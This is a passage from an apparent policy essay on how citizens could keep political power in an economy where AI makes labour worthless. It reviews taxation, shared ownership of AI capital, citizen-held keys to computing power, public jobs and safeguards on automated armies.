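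The commenter thought a democracy where labour was worthless would still be more stable than past monarchies, because it would have a settled way to choose the next ruler and fewer credible challengers. Reliable AI might even strengthen the law by giving officials less room to ignore it.

The post's author answered that institutions last because the people in them need one another, and that they might survive for a while out of inertia once that need had gone. Suppose an owner pays 40 in tax, the state gives the money to citizens, and they spend it on the owner's goods. The owner gets the money back but has in effect given away goods worth 40, and would do better to trade them for something another owner makes. Owners would therefore always have a reason to lobby against the tax, and democracy could end gradually rather than all at once.

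The disagreement is partly about who would enforce the law. Amodei and *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* both warn that rulers would no longer depend on police and soldiers who can refuse to cooperate. The commenter who defended votes and law agreed that coups would be easier if fewer people had to take part, and called for stronger formal checks on whoever commands the machines.

An automated army could be built to obey an order only if the president, the legislature and a court had all approved it. A president who cancelled an election could not then use the army to enforce the decision unless the other two agreed. But anyone who could secretly change the software could remove the requirement, and AI is harder for armies to inspect than a tank. Another commenter described a scenario in which one government automates the army with little thought for safeguards, and a later president who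 loses an election uses it to stay in office with the help of a few loyalists. To prevent this, the safeguards would have to be in place before the army was automated.

### Taxing an economy without wages

Governments that wanted to support everyone could probably raise the money. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out how taxes might change as AI takes over the economy. Anton Korinek is an unpaid adviser to the AI company Anthropic, which had no part in the paper.

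Taxes on wages would fail first. If labour's share of national income fell to 5 per cent, even a tax that took all wages would raise only 5 per cent of national income. Korinek and Lockwood would rely instead on a consumption tax. A consumption tax held at 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a single 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. An owner with 1,000 to spend can buy goods worth only 800, because the other 200 goes in tax. Owners would still pay this tax when they spent their wealth, even if wages disappeared.

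Governments could collect such a tax through their existing value added tax systems and apply it to AI services that people buy for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing chips and robots at this stage, because that would discourage companies from building machines that make everyone richer.

A consumption tax works only if the owners spend. AI systems might eventually use most of what they produce to build more AI, leaving little for people. At that point, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 per cent. If AI systems owned capital worth 1,000 and earned 100 in a year, a 4 per cent tax would take 40 and leave 60 to reinvest. The next year, their capital would be worth 1,060 and the tax would raise 42.4. A higher rate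 would give people more now but slow the growth that pays for later benefits.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds precedents for change on this scale. Governments responded to earlier economic upheavals, sometimes late, with the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax. But all of those economies still needed workers. Korinek and Lockwood's model, which can show how a government should raise money, also assumes that the government pays everyone the same amount. It therefore can't explain why a government that no longer needed its people would keep paying them.

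### Owning the machines

People might be safer if they owned part of the machines. Korinek and Lockwood discuss several ways to arrange this before wages fall. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies, or every citizen could receive shares directly, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. Companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Shares act as insurance because they pay a lot if AI makes labour worthless, and little if AI disappoints and people keep their wages.

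Autor dislikes basic income but supports giving every child some capital at birth. It would grow over twenty years, and would also give ordinary people a vote on how companies use their capital. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them.

Bruenig doubts that a few AI companies will make the enormous profits many people expect. Customers can switch between hundreds of models, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run some of the best ones for free. If Bruenig is right, shares in the leading AI companies would be poor insurance, and a fund would need to own part of everything that profits from cheap machine labour, including land, power stations and chip factories.

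Norway has never had a government that wanted to stop sharing its fund's wealth, but Alaska has come closer. The state saves part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the cut was lawful. The savings stayed in the fund because Alaska's constitution protects them, which suggests that a constitution can protect a fund better than it protects the payments from it.

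Shares in people's own names would be harder to cancel than a state benefit, since a government that seized them would alarm other owners. Small shareholders would also gain some protection from using the same courts and property law as billionaires. But they could still lose control without a seizure, because founders can keep shares with extra votes and poor people may sell theirs for cash. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group of businessmen acquired much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also make the shares more like a state benefit.

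### Giving citizens something to withhold

Dividends can replace people's wages, but not the power they had from being able to strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest giving citizens a resource that they could withhold, as workers withhold labour. They expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, so computing power is the obvious candidate. Suppose that citizens controlled half of a country's computing power in equal shares. If 30 per cent of them withdrew their shares for a week, as in a general strike, the economy would lose 15 per cent of its computing power for that week.

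*The benevolence of the butcher* proposes something similar. Every citizen would hold a piece of a cryptographic key, and the AI would not accept orders without the key. The author wanted thousands or millions of people acting together to have real power, without any single person being able to freeze the country, but did not know how to achieve this.

An order could require pieces from only some citizens. If it needed them from 70 per cent, any group larger than 30 per cent could block it. This would protect a minority of that size from a government that wanted to abolish elections, but it would also let the minority shut down hospitals to win an unrelated dispute. The rule might therefore have to apply only to certain orders, such as those to an automated army.

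Keys are weaker than labour in that they matter only while the machines check for them. An employer cannot copy a striking electrician's skill overnight, but a government could build machines that do not check for keys, change the software in existing ones, or stop people's benefits until they handed over their keys. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep track of where advanced chips are. This might help to expose a secret data centre, but only if someone independent of the government could see the records.

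### Citizens who contribute

David Autor thinks democracy needs people to contribute as well as make claims on the state. Workers pay taxes and make things, and in return they expect pensions, schools and protection. In Mounk's interview *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor warned that without work, most people would still make claims on the state but nobody would see them as contributing. The owners of a few companies could call themselves the makers and ask what right anyone else had to their money. Autor adds that taxing a few rich people to support everybody else has not usually worked.

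This is an argument about what people consider fair, and a basic income would not answer it. Autor doubts that labour will lose all its value, and notes that people, unlike the horses that engines replaced, can own capital and vote. Autor also acknowledges that the attitude may be stronger in the United States than elsewhere. Alaskans do no work for their dividend and do not seem ashamed to claim it.

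In *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which Google DeepMind supported, the political scientist Julian Jacobs tested how much people value work apart from the pay. Pollsters surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Of these, 81 per cent were satisfied with their jobs. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. A third valued it mainly for its purpose or interest, 23 per cent for the company of others and 17 per cent for status. Most said they would leave if they received their current salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth would stay even if that income were 120 per cent of their salary. Low earners were about as likely as high earners to say this.

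These figures support Autor's view that money cannot replace everything people get from a job. They don't show that democracy would suffer, because the survey measured attachment to work and some political attitudes, not support for democracy. The most relevant result is that, among workers who expect AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who value work for its purpose, company or status showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged". Such people might turn against elected governments, but they might also vote for reform. The survey also does not test whether owners and officials would still respect the claims of people who did no work, which is Autor's other concern.

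Some economists would therefore try to keep human work valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, favour technology that makes people's skills worth more by expanding what they can do. Autor's examples include tools that would let nurses do work that only doctors do now. The American government could encourage this because it pays for about half the country's health care. Taxes on robots could also push inventors towards tools that help workers. But Korinek and Lockwood report that such steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value, so it can delay full automation but offers no protection afterwards.

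Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to several Democratic presidents, wants the state to create jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) recalls that Franklin Roosevelt chose public works in the 1930s even though aides told him cheques would be cheaper. Roosevelt thought people on relief needed to keep their self-respect, and that taxpayers would support the programme for longer if recipients contributed. Sperling wants a similar programme today, particularly in care, and would count looking after relatives as a contribution. The public seems to favour this approach. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54 per cent of Americans wanted good jobs to be the response to AI unemployment, and 17 per cent preferred direct payments.

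Public jobs would probably make it easier for voters to see one another as contributors. They would not restore leverage if machines could do the same work, because the state could end the programme without losing anything it needed. They might still help people to organise, since colleagues meet every day. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs stay in touch with an organisation. People without jobs could not strike, but organised protesters are harder to ignore than scattered ones, and students have helped to bring down dictatorships without having economic leverage.

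A country could also keep some essential work for people by refusing to build the machines that would do it. *The benevolence of the butcher* considers allowing AI but not capable robots, so that people would still have to grow food and make steel. Workers would keep real leverage, and a government that wanted to remove it would need years to build the robots. But the country would give up much of the wealth that AI could bring, and people would go on doing hard physical jobs mainly to keep their political power. The post also argues that a society unable to stop itself from creating such AI probably couldn't stop itself from building robots.

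### If a government wanted to cancel them

| Support | How a government could cancel it | What could stop the government |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income and other benefits | Stop paying, or pay only its supporters | Fair elections |
| Public fund | Keep or redirect the income | Fair elections, a constitution and courts |
| Shares in people's own names | Seize them, or let large owners reduce their value | Courts, and other owners who fear for their property |
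| Public jobs | Close the programme | Fair elections and organised workers |
| Keys to computing power | Build machines that ignore the keys | Independent control of chips and software |
| Work that only people can do | Build robots to do it | The time and money this takes |

Benefits and public jobs are the easiest to cancel, because a government only has to stop paying. To take away shares or constitutionally protected funds, it would have to defy a court, which takes longer and warns people that something is wrong. People could still use keys and reserved work to hurt a government that had stopped obeying courts and voters. But these two proposals are the least developed, and keys would be useless if the government controlled the factories that make the chips.

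The supports in the first four rows all depend on courts or elections, which depend on the people or machines that enforce their decisions. A country that gave every citizen shares but let one person command an automated police force would have done very little to protect its democracy. Dividing control of that force would protect democracy more than a generous basic income would, because a legislature that still held power could restore a payment an earlier government had cancelled.

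Valuable labour would not reliably pass this test either. Black voters in Louisiana were disenfranchised even though their labour was valuable. Several imperfect supports might protect a democracy better than any one of them, as long as no single decision could cancel them all. If the same ministry paid the basic income, managed the fund and held the keys, its minister could threaten all three.
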